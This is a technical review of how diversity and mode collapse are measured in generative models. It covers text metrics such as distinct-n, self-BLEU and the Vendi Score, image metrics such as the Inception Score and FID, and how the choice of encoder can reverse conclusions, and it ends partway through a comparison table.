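# How the choice of embedding space decides what counts as output diversity or collapse

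## What a diversity measurement is made of

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as text or images, and then produces new material of the same kind. Most such models pick their output partly at random, so the same request can bring different results. Researchers have two terms for results that differ little from one another. Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should be able to produce. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, described it for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns by competing against a second network. A collapsed generator produces "only a single sample or a small family of very similar samples". Homogenization means that a set of outputs is more alike than a stated comparison set, such as people's answers to the same question. The worry about homogenization is partly cultural.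 If billions of people do creative work with models that converge on a narrow range of responses, human expression as a whole could narrow too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, take this concern seriously but dispute some of the evidence for it.

Sometimes collapse is plain to the eye. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and looked at the replies it ranked highest. For "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" the top reply was the same: "I don't know." Nobody needs a metric to notice that. Present-day models write long, fluent answers that rarely repeat word for word, and there people do need one. Every such metric rests on five choices:

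1. The sample: which outputs enter the calculation, from which prompts and models, and how many.
2. The representation: what the metric turns each output into before comparing it with anything. This can be a sequence of words, a vector of numbers or a label.
3. The pairwise comparison: the rule for how alike two representations are.
4. The aggregation: the formula that makes one number out of all the comparisons.
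5. The comparison set: the other outputs against which someone calls that number high or low.

Published papers tend to report the final number and give little detail about the rest of the measurement. The sample alone can change what the number means. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored six language models' summaries of different news articles, so high similarity there points to boilerplate that recurs regardless of the article. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for 50 answers each to one request, "Write a metaphor about time", so some similarity is bound to come from the request itself. The result also depends on which models' answers are compared. Of the twelve topics they tried, time was the least diverse when they compared answers only within each model, and the third least diverse when they pooled all 750 answers.

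The comparison set matters just as much, because answers are only homogeneous relative to other answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) defines the homogenization gap as the mean similarity of two answers to the same prompt from the same model, minus the mean similarity of two answers from different people. With one alternative encoder (the network that produces the vectors), the gap was positive in 285 of 299 combinations of model and language. A measure that only counts shared runs of four characters gave the gap the same sign as the study's main encoder in 97.7% of the combinations. So a finding of homogenization can hold when the representation changes, at least if the comparison set stays fixed. Other studies compare with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes it much easier for a model's answers to count as homogeneous.

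### Scores computed from words

The oldest text metrics leave the output as words and count repetition. Their unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or characters; a run of two words is a bigram. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

A higher distinct-n score means more varied text. Li and colleagues, who introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2, divided the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of words. It is now more common to divide by the total number of n-grams, which gives a different value for the same text when n is greater than 1.

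Self-BLEU runs the other way. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with a set of reference texts. Zhu and colleagues had the idea of using a model's own outputs as the references. For a set S of outputs, in the notation of *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), the formula is

self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

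where the sum runs over every output s. A high value means that each text overlaps heavily with the rest, which Zhu and colleagues read as mode collapse. When they trained generators on image captions, the one called LeakGAN matched held-out human captions best and yet scored 0.966 on self-BLEU with bigrams, against 0.916 for a plain language model. Its captions looked more like the real ones and more like each other.

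The compression ratio gets at repetition through a file compressor. One joins all the outputs into a single file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repeated strings compress well, so a higher ratio means more redundancy and less diversity. (The prose of *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes the fraction upside down in places; its formula and its tables use the version given here.)

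The same compressor can work on a different representation of the text. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compresses the resulting string of tags. Two sentences with the same grammatical template then count as repetition even if they share no words. The choice of representation also matters for the news summaries. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut every text to the length of the shortest, because length alone changes most of these scores, and found model summaries less diverse than human ones by compression ratio and self-BLEU. A similarity score built on a neural network's word vectors barely differed between the sources, so a study using only that score would probably have missed the difference between people and models.

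### Scores computed from vectors

An embedding is a vector that a trained encoder assigns to a text or an image, with the aim of placing similar items close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. One minus the cosine then serves as a distance. Mean pairwise distance, which *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses as its primary metric for sets of ideas, is the average over all pairs among n outputs:

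D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik (2025) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that counting categories and averaging distances were the two most common families of diversity measure.

An average distance is hard to interpret on its own. If a model produces m equally common and completely different kinds of output, two outputs drawn at random differ with probability 1 − 1/m. That is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of kinds raises the score by less. Ecologists had the same problem when counting species, and they switched to effective numbers. An effective number is how many equally common, completely distinct items would be as diverse as the observed set. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023)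 brought this idea to machine learning in a form that doesn't need species labels.

The Vendi Score starts from a table K with n rows and n columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of outputs i and j. The similarity function is the user's choice, under two conditions: every item has similarity 1 with itself, and K is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its own principal directions.) Dividing K by n makes the diagonal entries sum to one, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n therefore sum to one as well. They behave like shares of a population, and the score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

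Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0

If all n outputs are identical, every entry of K is 1, so K/n has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. The entropy is then 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. If the n outputs are all orthogonal to each other, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every eigenvalue of K/n is 1/n, the entropy is log n, and the score is n. This is the maximum, so a sample of 50 answers can't score above 50, even if the model could produce many more distinct answers.

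Scores between the extremes need careful interpretation because very different sets of outputs can produce the same one. Two fairly similar outputs, with cosine similarity 0.8, give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. Ten outputs split nine to one between two unrelated labels, with similarity 1 within a label and 0 across labels, give the same two nonzero eigenvalues and therefore the same score.

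*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) adds a parameter q that sets how much rare items count. For the lopsided mixture, the score is 2 at q = 0, where every kind present counts equally, and 1.38 at the standard q = 1. It falls to 1.11 in the limit of infinite q, where only the most common kind matters. Someone looking for rare ideas could reasonably choose a low q, while someone looking for a dominant cliché could choose a high one.

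### The same vectors, added up differently

Even with a fixed representation, the way distances are combined into a score can reverse a ranking. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a unit square. When the points are piled equally on the four corners, the average pairwise distance is 0.91, the highest possible for any arrangement. When they are spread out over the square, it falls to 0.71. Averaging favours points at the extremes even if the middle is empty, so a model with four stock answers could score higher than one with sixteen different answers.

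The Vendi Score can fall when items move further apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova put three points on a circle, moved one of them further from both of the others, and found that the score dropped from 1.941 to 1.916. The score is computed from eigenvalues, which measure how evenly the vectors spread over axes. Once two vectors are more than a right angle apart, moving them further apart brings them closer to lying on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that any diversity measure should rise whenever a distance rises, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change continuously with the distances. No existing measure they examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both take too much computation to be practical.

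Schaeffer and colleagues ran into the same problem with real answers. Time was the least diverse of their twelve topics by average cosine similarity within each model, but the second most diverse by effective rank on the same embeddings. Effective rank applies the exponential-of-entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, rescaled to sum to one, so it depends on how many directions the answers vary in and not on how much they vary overall. The answers about time cluster tightly around one comparison, but the small variation among them is spread over many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues chose tightness as the relevant property for a claim about concentration. That seems right, but it is a decision about what "collapse" should mean, which can't be determined from the embeddings.

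*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 aggregations on sets of 10,000 items, made from simulated vectors or from Wikipedia texts sorted by topic. The sets varied in one respect at a time: how many categories there were (variety), how evenly the items filled them (balance), or how far apart the categories lay (disparity). Several aggregations beat mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, on all three components, and one called Graph Entropy did best overall. Yet in a later test by an overlapping team, adding scientific abstracts to a set of news texts slightly lowered Graph Entropy, from 6898.4 to 6897.5, while mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score both rose as expected. The original benchmark's ground truth for text is also a list of encyclopedia topics, so a measure that sorts those correctly could still be useless for telling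 two metaphors apart.

### One idea or three

A small example shows how much the representation alone can affect measured diversity. Here are two sets of three answers to a request for a metaphor about time.

Set A:
- Time is a river
- Time flows like a river
- Hours run past as a stream does

Set B:
- Time is a river
- Time is a thief
- Time is a weaver

Most readers would say that A expresses one idea in three wordings, which is form diversity (variation in how something is said), and that B expresses three ideas in one wording, which is content diversity (variation in what is said).

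Set A contains 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 bigrams. Only "a river" occurs twice, so 12 are different and distinct-2 is 12/13 = 0.92. Set B contains 9 bigrams, but "time is" and "is a" each occur three times, so only 5 are different and distinct-2 is 5/9 = 0.56. The original definition divides by the number of words instead, which gives 12/16 = 0.75 for Set A and 5/12 = 0.42 for Set B. With either denominator, Set A scores well above Set B, even though it contains only one idea.

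The crudeness of distinct-2 might explain this result, which can be checked by running the better formulas on the same words. The similarity of two answers is first defined as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together (the Jaccard index). Idea labels then replace the words, with "river" for everything in A and "river", "thief" and "weaver" for B. Similarity is now 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise.

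| Representation | Aggregation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | Distinct-2 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Sets of words | Mean pairwise distance | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Sets of words | Vendi Score | 2.74 | 2.15 |
| Idea labels | Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 1 |
| Idea labels | Vendi Score | 1 | 3 |

The formulas are the same in the upper and the lower rows. Only the representation has changed, and the ranking has turned over.

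Labelling also requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a stream is a kind of river. A stricter reader who kept them apart would give A two labels, in shares of two thirds and one third, and an effective number of 1.89. A very loose reader might put all six answers under "time as a thing that acts or moves" and give both sets a score of 1. With labels, others can at least inspect the decision, whereas with an encoder it lies in the training data and the weights.

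### What an encoder leaves out

To prove the general point behind the example, let f be an encoder and let P and Q be the output distributions of two models. Let f(P) and f(Q) be the distributions of the vectors obtained by encoding outputs drawn from P and Q, and suppose f(P) = f(Q). Any score of the kind described above depends only on the vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Since n vectors from the first model have the same distribution as n vectors from the second, the score also has the same distribution for both models. Its expected value is therefore equal for both, however different P and Q are.

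For example, an encoder that counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order gives "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" the same vector. If one model always writes the first sentence and another writes each sentence half the time, both models have a mean pairwise distance of 0 and a Vendi Score of 1. No other way of aggregating the vectors will distinguish the models, because every output has the same vector.

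Trained encoders rarely map two texts to exactly the same point, but the argument also holds approximately when the points are close. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and replacing one set of outputs with another moves each vector by at most ε. Then the cosine of any pair changes by at most 2ε, and so does the mean pairwise distance. A difference that barely moves the vectors will therefore barely change the score, even if it matters greatly to a reader.

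An encoder can just as easily make the opposite error and assign distant vectors to outputs that a user would call the same. Li and colleagues found a version of this in 2015, when adding a standard diversity technique to their system gave them more varied words without more varied meanings, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". Users usually care about functional diversity, the variation that makes a meaningful difference for the task at hand. A score based on f can track it reliably only if outputs that differ for the user also get different vectors, and if those differences are large compared with everything else the vectors encode. A model that only ever produced answers like those in Set A would have undergone behavioural collapse, a narrowing of its ideas whatever happens to its wording, but would still score as varied on any metric built on words. So this can happen in principle,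 but how often it happens with real models and real encoders is an empirical question.

Whether language models' essays are less diverse than people's depends on what the encoder measures, so two encoders can give different answers and both be right. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder trained for meaning, mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the people's essays and 0.824 for the models'. With an encoder trained for writing style, it was 0.348 for the people's essays and 0.089 for the models'. Different encoders don't share a common scale, so only distances from the same encoder can be compared. On that basis, the two groups were practically tied on meaning, while the distance for style was roughly four times as large among the people's essays.

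The philosopher Nelson Goodman made that argument about similarity in general decades earlier, in an essay translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Any two things share some property, so calling them similar without saying how tells us nothing. Counting shared properties doesn't help, Goodman argued, because if every class of things counts as a property, any two things share exactly as many as any other two. One has to pick the properties that matter, and those depend on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going. Goodman concluded that once we name the property, the word "similar" adds nothing, because we can just say that both things have it. Psychologists have since built models that keep the notion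 of similarity usable by making the choice and weighting of features an explicit part of its definition, though somebody still has to choose them. The idea labels for the river, the thief and the weaver are an explicit choice of this kind.

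## Image generators scored through an ImageNet classifier

For about a decade, researchers have compared image generators using Inception-v3, a network designed to classify photographs. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "container ship", "milk can" and "Japanese spaniel", and it gives any image a probability for each class. The two best-known scores for image generators, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), both use this network's representation of images. Two pictures of the same breed of dog may differ in many ways that don't help distinguish that breed from others, and those differences can have little effect on either score.

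### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first asked paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the set-up of the task, and annotators became much better at spotting fakes once they got feedback on their mistakes. As an alternative, Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic score. Let p(y|x) be the class probabilities that Inception-v3 returns for a generated image x, and let p(y) be the average of those probabilities over all generated images. Then

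Inception Score = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) = Σ p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p(y) ), summed over the classes y

An image with one clear object should give a p(y|x) concentrated on one class, and a varied set of images should give a p(y) spread over many. The divergence between the two is large when both hold. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score agreed very well with their annotators' judgments, and recommended computing it on 50,000 images because it partly measures diversity.

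*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) showed that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x), where H(y) is the Shannon entropy of p(y) and H(y|x) is the average entropy of p(y|x). The exponential of an entropy is an effective number, as in the Vendi Score. The Inception Score is therefore the effective number of ImageNet classes among the outputs, divided by a factor that grows with the network's average uncertainty about each image. It lies between 1 and 1,000.

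Now take a generator that can produce only 1,000 images, one for each class, and outputs them equally often. Suppose Inception-v3 assigns each image to its class with probability 1. Then p(y) is 1/1,000 for every class, and the sum for each image has a single nonzero term:

1 × log( 1 ÷ 1/1,000 ) = log 1,000 ≈ 6.91

The average over images is also log 1,000, and its exponential is 1,000, the highest score possible. Anyone who asked this generator for a Japanese spaniel would get the same picture every time. A second generator with a million different pictures per class, all classified with the same certainty, would also score 1,000. A third that produced only Japanese spaniels, all different, would score 1, because p(y|x) and p(y) would be identical. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* criticized the score in 2018 because one good sample per class is enough to maximize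 it.

Barratt and Sharma calculated a score of about 64 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, far below the maximum, so the generator with 1,000 pictures would score more than fifteen times higher than real photographs. They also built something close to that generator. Their program started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until Inception-v3 was confident of a given class, and moved on to the next class. The resulting images scored 986. The score also varied with the version of Inception-v3 used. Two versions with almost the same accuracy gave one set of small photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9, a gap large enough to account for some published claims of progress.

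### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID replaced the Inception Score as the main yardstick. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that the older score never looks at real images at all. Their own measure compares generated images with real ones, and it uses an earlier stage of the network. Just before Inception-v3 computes its class probabilities, it summarizes the image in 2,048 numbers, or features. One collects these features for the real images and for, say, 50,000 generated ones, and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each collection. FID treats both collections as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and measures the Fréchet distance between them:

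FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and a score of 0 means the two means are equal and so are the two covariances.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the class averages of real images vary with a standard deviation of 4, and the images within each class vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3. Real images overall then have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5. If the one-image-per-class generator produces an image exactly at each class average, its outputs have the right mean but a standard deviation of only 4. The FID is then (5 − 4)² = 1, which reflects the lost variation within classes that the Inception Score did not detect.

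However, the distance measures only the total spread. If the 1,000 pictures are a little more extreme, with a standard deviation of 5, the distance falls to 0 even though every class still has only one picture. With all 2,048 features, 1,000 pictures can't match perfectly because they can vary in at most 999 directions, but quite small sets come close. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) scored random subsets of real ImageNet photographs against the full training set. A subset of 10,000, less than 1% of the data, had an FID of 4.13, and one of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. A program that only replayed those 50,000 photographs would have a better FID than every generator in the paper's comparison except four that other researchers had trained directly on Fréchet distances.

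### A lower FID without better images

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) doubted that using features instead of class probabilities removes the dependence on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because only one simple layer separates the features from the class scores. Much of their evidence comes from FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". They mapped which parts of a portrait affect FID most and found that these were mostly outside the face, where those objects would be.

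They then tried to lower FID without touching the generator, a well-known GAN called StyleGAN2. In the first experiment they counted the top class of each of 50,000 real images, and discarded generated images whose class had already filled its quota. Making the two class histograms match in this way lowered FID by about 10% across five datasets. In the second experiment they produced 250,000 candidates, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. To check whether the images had improved, they recalculated the Fréchet distance with other encoders:

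| Encoder | What it learned from | Portraits, classes matched | Portraits, weights optimized | Places, weights optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet class labels | −11.3% | −66.4% | −72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet class labels | −8.5% | −37.0% | −38.5% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | −0.7% | −12.7% | −16.7% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | −0.7% | −4.3% | −11.1% |

For the portraits, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remark that a 60% improvement would normally be an obvious breakthrough, but their image grids show no clear improvement. Images with large weights had visible defects about as often as images with small weights. When they optimized the weights using only the network's class scores, FID still fell by 58%, so most of the gain could be obtained from class information alone.

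In the second experiment, FID improved by two thirds even though the set contained fewer distinct images than the ordinary sample. The 50,000 images were drawn with replacement from 250,000 candidates, so images could repeat. Even with equal weights, this yields only about 45,300 different images, and unequal weights yield fewer. The ordinary sample had no such repeats.

This can also happen unintentionally. Some GANs are trained with the help of a second network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared one of these, Projected FastGAN, with a StyleGAN2 that had about the same FID. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its Fréchet distance was much worse when computed with CLIP features. The researchers think that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the pretrained network into the generator, which then reproduced the features that FID depends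 on.

### Forty-one generators and a thousand participants

A year later, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators, which other groups had trained on four datasets: ImageNet, portraits, bedrooms and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. After 40 practice rounds with feedback, more than 1,000 paid participants judged single images as real or fake, giving 207,000 answers in total. Stein and colleagues measured realism as the share of wrong answers, where 50% would mean that people were guessing. They compared this with 17 metrics, which they calculated with nine encoders.

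Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, fooled people most often on every dataset except the portraits. On ImageNet, participants were wrong 29% of the time about DiT, a diffusion model, and 15% of the time about StyleGAN-XL, a GAN. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception features, including FID, correlated strongly with the human results, and GANs tended to get better FIDs than their realism warranted.

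Stein and colleagues then kept the Fréchet formula but replaced the encoder with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels. On ImageNet, the six diffusion models now took the first six of eleven places, ahead of all the GANs. Vashist and colleagues later reported nearly equal FIDs for DiT and StyleGAN-XL, 1.92 and 2.09, but Fréchet distances of 109 and 318 with DINOv2 features. SwAV, another network trained without class labels, was not an improvement. An earlier group had proposed it as the replacement, but it agreed rather poorly with the participants.

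The participants judged only realism, so FID, which also measures diversity, could have been right to mark the diffusion models down if their images were convincing but too similar. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi Score, and the result is the clearest case in their study of the choice of encoder reversing a conclusion about diversity. They compared two versions of DiT, one ordinary and one with strong guidance, which pushes each image harder towards the requested class. From looking at the images, they judged it evident that strong guidance made those within a class more alike. They calculated the score once for 50,000 images from all classes together, and once for 100 images of each class separately, averaged over the classes.

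| Encoder | All classes: ordinary | All classes: strong guidance | Within class: ordinary | Within class: strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.0 | 129.9 | 5.50 | 3.25 |
| CLIP | 27.6 | 31.9 | 10.17 | 5.72 |
| ConvNeXt | 824.3 | 687.6 | 23.52 | 8.73 |
| DINOv2 | 688.5 | 671.5 | 14.17 | 5.61 |

When all classes are pooled, Inception features make the narrowed model look almost 50% more diverse than the ordinary one, while DINOv2 features make it look slightly less diverse. Within classes, strong guidance greatly reduces diversity as measured by all four encoders.

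The likely reason is that two images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes share a class only once in 1,000 times, so a score for the whole set depends almost entirely on how far apart the classes are. Strong guidance makes every image more typical of its class. In a classifier's features, this can move the classes further apart even as each one shrinks, which is a mild version of what happens with the one-image-per-class generator. The encoder is only part of the cause, since the Inception features ranked the two models correctly once the sample was right. Training on class labels isn't the whole explanation either, because ConvNeXt is also a supervised classifier, though trained on a larger set of classes, and it ranked the models correctly both ways.

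Stein and colleagues used the within-class scores to reject the defence of FID. GigaGAN, for example, was further from the diversity of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID. But the replacement that Stein and colleagues prefer, Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, ranked the strongly guided DiT second of eleven generators, even though it had lost more than half of its within-class diversity as measured with the same encoder. They acknowledge that this distance puts more weight on realism than on diversity.

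### How good the reasons for Inception were

People had sensible reasons to keep using Inception-v3. Everyone else used it, it was cheap to run, and its scores matched what people saw.

The last of these was true when the practice began. Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage to photographs of celebrities, and FID rose steadily, whereas the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The generators of the time had FIDs in the tens, and a drop from 70 to 57 on pictures of bedrooms could well mean visibly better pictures. Stein and colleagues still found a correlation between FID and human judgement on CIFAR-10. Problems arise when FID is used to judge small differences between good models of different designs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues continue to recommend it for spotting failed training runs, tracking a run's progress and comparing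 settings of one model, partly based on reports from people who had trained over 10,000 generators. *AdvFD*, a paper from August 2026 on training with Fréchet distances, still describes FID as simple and widely correlated with visual quality.

Computing time is now a weak argument against replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2. Stein and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one graphics card to encode 50,000 images with the version of DINOv2 they recommend, which is little compared with the time needed to train a generator. DINOv2 also needed fewer images, since its error with 20,000 was about as large as Inception-v3's with 50,000.

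Comparability is the best of the three reasons. Researchers can compare a new model's FID with nine years of published results, as long as everyone uses the same network weights, number of images and resizing method, all of which affect the value. Scores from FID's successors aren't yet comparable across papers in this way. Stein and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 79 for DiT with DINOv2 features, while Vashist and colleagues report 109 for a metric with the same name, using a larger version of DINOv2 and more images. The differences between encoders are far greater. *HistoFID*, a 2026 study of microscope images of tissue, found that the distance for the same comparison varied about thirty-fold among six encoders.

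### What researchers use in 2026

FID is still the most widely used metric, but it is no longer informative at the top of the rankings. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score below 1.5, yet people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a generator directly to minimize FID, which brought it down to 0.72. When they trained with newer encoders, the images looked better but the FID was often worse.

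The closest thing to a successor is the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, which many papers now report alongside FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* reported both in February 2026, along with the Inception Score. Switching to DINOv2 features can reverse a judgement that involves diversity. Vashist and colleagues compared BigGAN, an older GAN, with IMM, a newer model that produces an image in a single step. IMM's images are visibly more varied, but BigGAN has the better FID, 6.67 against 8.11. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance favours IMM, 384 against 743. Recall computed with DINOv2, the share of real images that fall within the region covered by generated ones, is 0.38 for IMM and 0.06 for BigGAN.

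Any single encoder can become a target, though, so some groups now use several. Yang and colleagues divide the distance of the generated images by the distance of the real validation images, separately for each encoder:

ratio = distance(generated, training) ÷ distance(validation, training)

A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as fresh real photographs are. They average this ratio over six encoders, including Inception-v3, DINOv2 and CLIP. An FID of 0.72 corresponds to a ratio of 0.43, which would mean the generated images are closer to the training set than fresh real photographs are, but the best six-encoder average they achieved was 1.89. By September 2026, *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* had adopted this average. As a sensible precaution, it trains on three of the encoders and also reports results for the other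 three.

That precaution addresses a real problem. In June 2026, *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* compared generators trained to match the features of different encoders, and found that training on Inception features gave an FID that measurements with CLIP and DINOv2 features did not support. With both CLIP and DINOv2 features, that generator also scored lower on recall and coverage, which measure diversity, than generators trained on features learned without labels. DINOv2 features can also mislead. One generator in the study had collapsed almost completely but still scored high on two measures of realism with DINOv2 features, because the few kinds of image it produced were all close to real ones.

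Some of FID's faults remain whichever encoder is used. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, and it combines realism and diversity into one number. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* showed in May 2026 that FID behaves differently depending on which real images serve as the reference, and that replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 doesn't remove this dependence.

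Vashist and colleagues propose two separate numbers instead. For diversity, they find the nearest generated image to each real one and average the distances, so a lower value means better coverage of the real data. The one-image-per-class generator would do badly on this measure, because most real spaniels would be far from its only spaniel. BigGAN scores 70.7, one-step IMM 60.0 and DiT 53.9, which fits the pictures and the reputation of GANs for mode collapse. But these distances are also computed from DINOv2 features, so they miss any variation that DINOv2 leaves out.

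## Text-to-image diversity checked against human raters

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Most services return several pictures per prompt so that users can choose, but users disagree about how the pictures should differ. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities.

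Stein and colleagues asked people only about realism. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people compare the diversity of sets of generated images. They then computed the Vendi Score with different encoders and checked how often the results matched people's choices.

### Why raters need a named attribute

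Before comparing any models, Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether people can do this task at all. They generated images for which they knew the right answer. For flowers and colour, they made three sets of eight:

- roses in eight colours
- eight kinds of flower, all red
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

The roses and the mixed flowers are equally diverse in colour, and both are more diverse in colour than the red flowers. There were ten such groups, including animals with backgrounds and buildings with styles. Annotators saw two sets side by side and could answer left, right, equal or "unable to answer".

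When the question named only the concept, such as "flower", annotators matched the answer key 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, which is no better than guessing. When it also named the attribute, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight. Asking annotators to count the different colours in each set before answering raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%.

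Annotators scored low when no attribute was named, but their answers could still be sensible. Someone who saw eight species of red flower could reasonably call the set diverse, yet be marked wrong because the answer key was based on colour, which nobody had told them. Naming an attribute is also more practical, because a concept with ten attributes of five values each has almost ten million combinations, too many for any realistic set of images to cover.

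The answer key was also flawed, since varied prompts don't always produce visibly varied images. In a set meant to show chairs in eight materials, all annotators counted only three or four kinds because several of the materials looked alike.

### How five models ranked

For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues gave a language model examples such as "Apple. An image of an apple. Color." and asked for at least 95 more, none involving people. They then removed ambiguous concept-attribute pairs, such as food and cuisine, which left 86 pairs covering food and drink, nature, and human-made objects.

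Each of five image models produced 20 images per prompt, from which the researchers drew ten random sets of eight. Raters saw a set from one model next to a set from another, counted the values of the attribute in each, and chose the more diverse set. Five raters judged each comparison. Including the pilot runs, the researchers collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement at chance level, was above 0.8 for every pair of models.

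The researchers took the most common answer for each comparison, then the most common result for each concept, and tested whether one model won significantly more concepts than the other. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, as neither was significantly worse than any other model. DALL-E 3 beat only Imagen 2.5, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 beat no other model. On an automatic test of how well images match their prompts, Imagen 3 had the same average as Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, so its variety didn't come from ignoring the prompts.

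### Encoders against raters

Albuquerque and colleagues then computed a Vendi Score for each set and counted a comparison as correct if the set with the higher score was the one raters had called more diverse. They left out ties, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Three of the encoders took only the image: Inception, a newer ImageNet classifier called ViT, and DINOv2. The other two, CLIP and PaLI, also took text. CLIP's embedding combined the image and the text. PaLI is a model that answers questions about pictures, and its embeddings came from points in the network after it had merged the image with the question. The researchers also tried labels instead of vectors, counting the different first words in PaLI's answers across the images.

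| Comparisons | Agreement with the correct answer or the raters | Differences between encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets with known answers | Depended on the encoder | ViT best, then PaLI's one-word answers; Inception poor |
| All comparisons of models | About 65% | Not significant |
| Raters' counts more than 4 apart | About 80% | Image-only encoders best |

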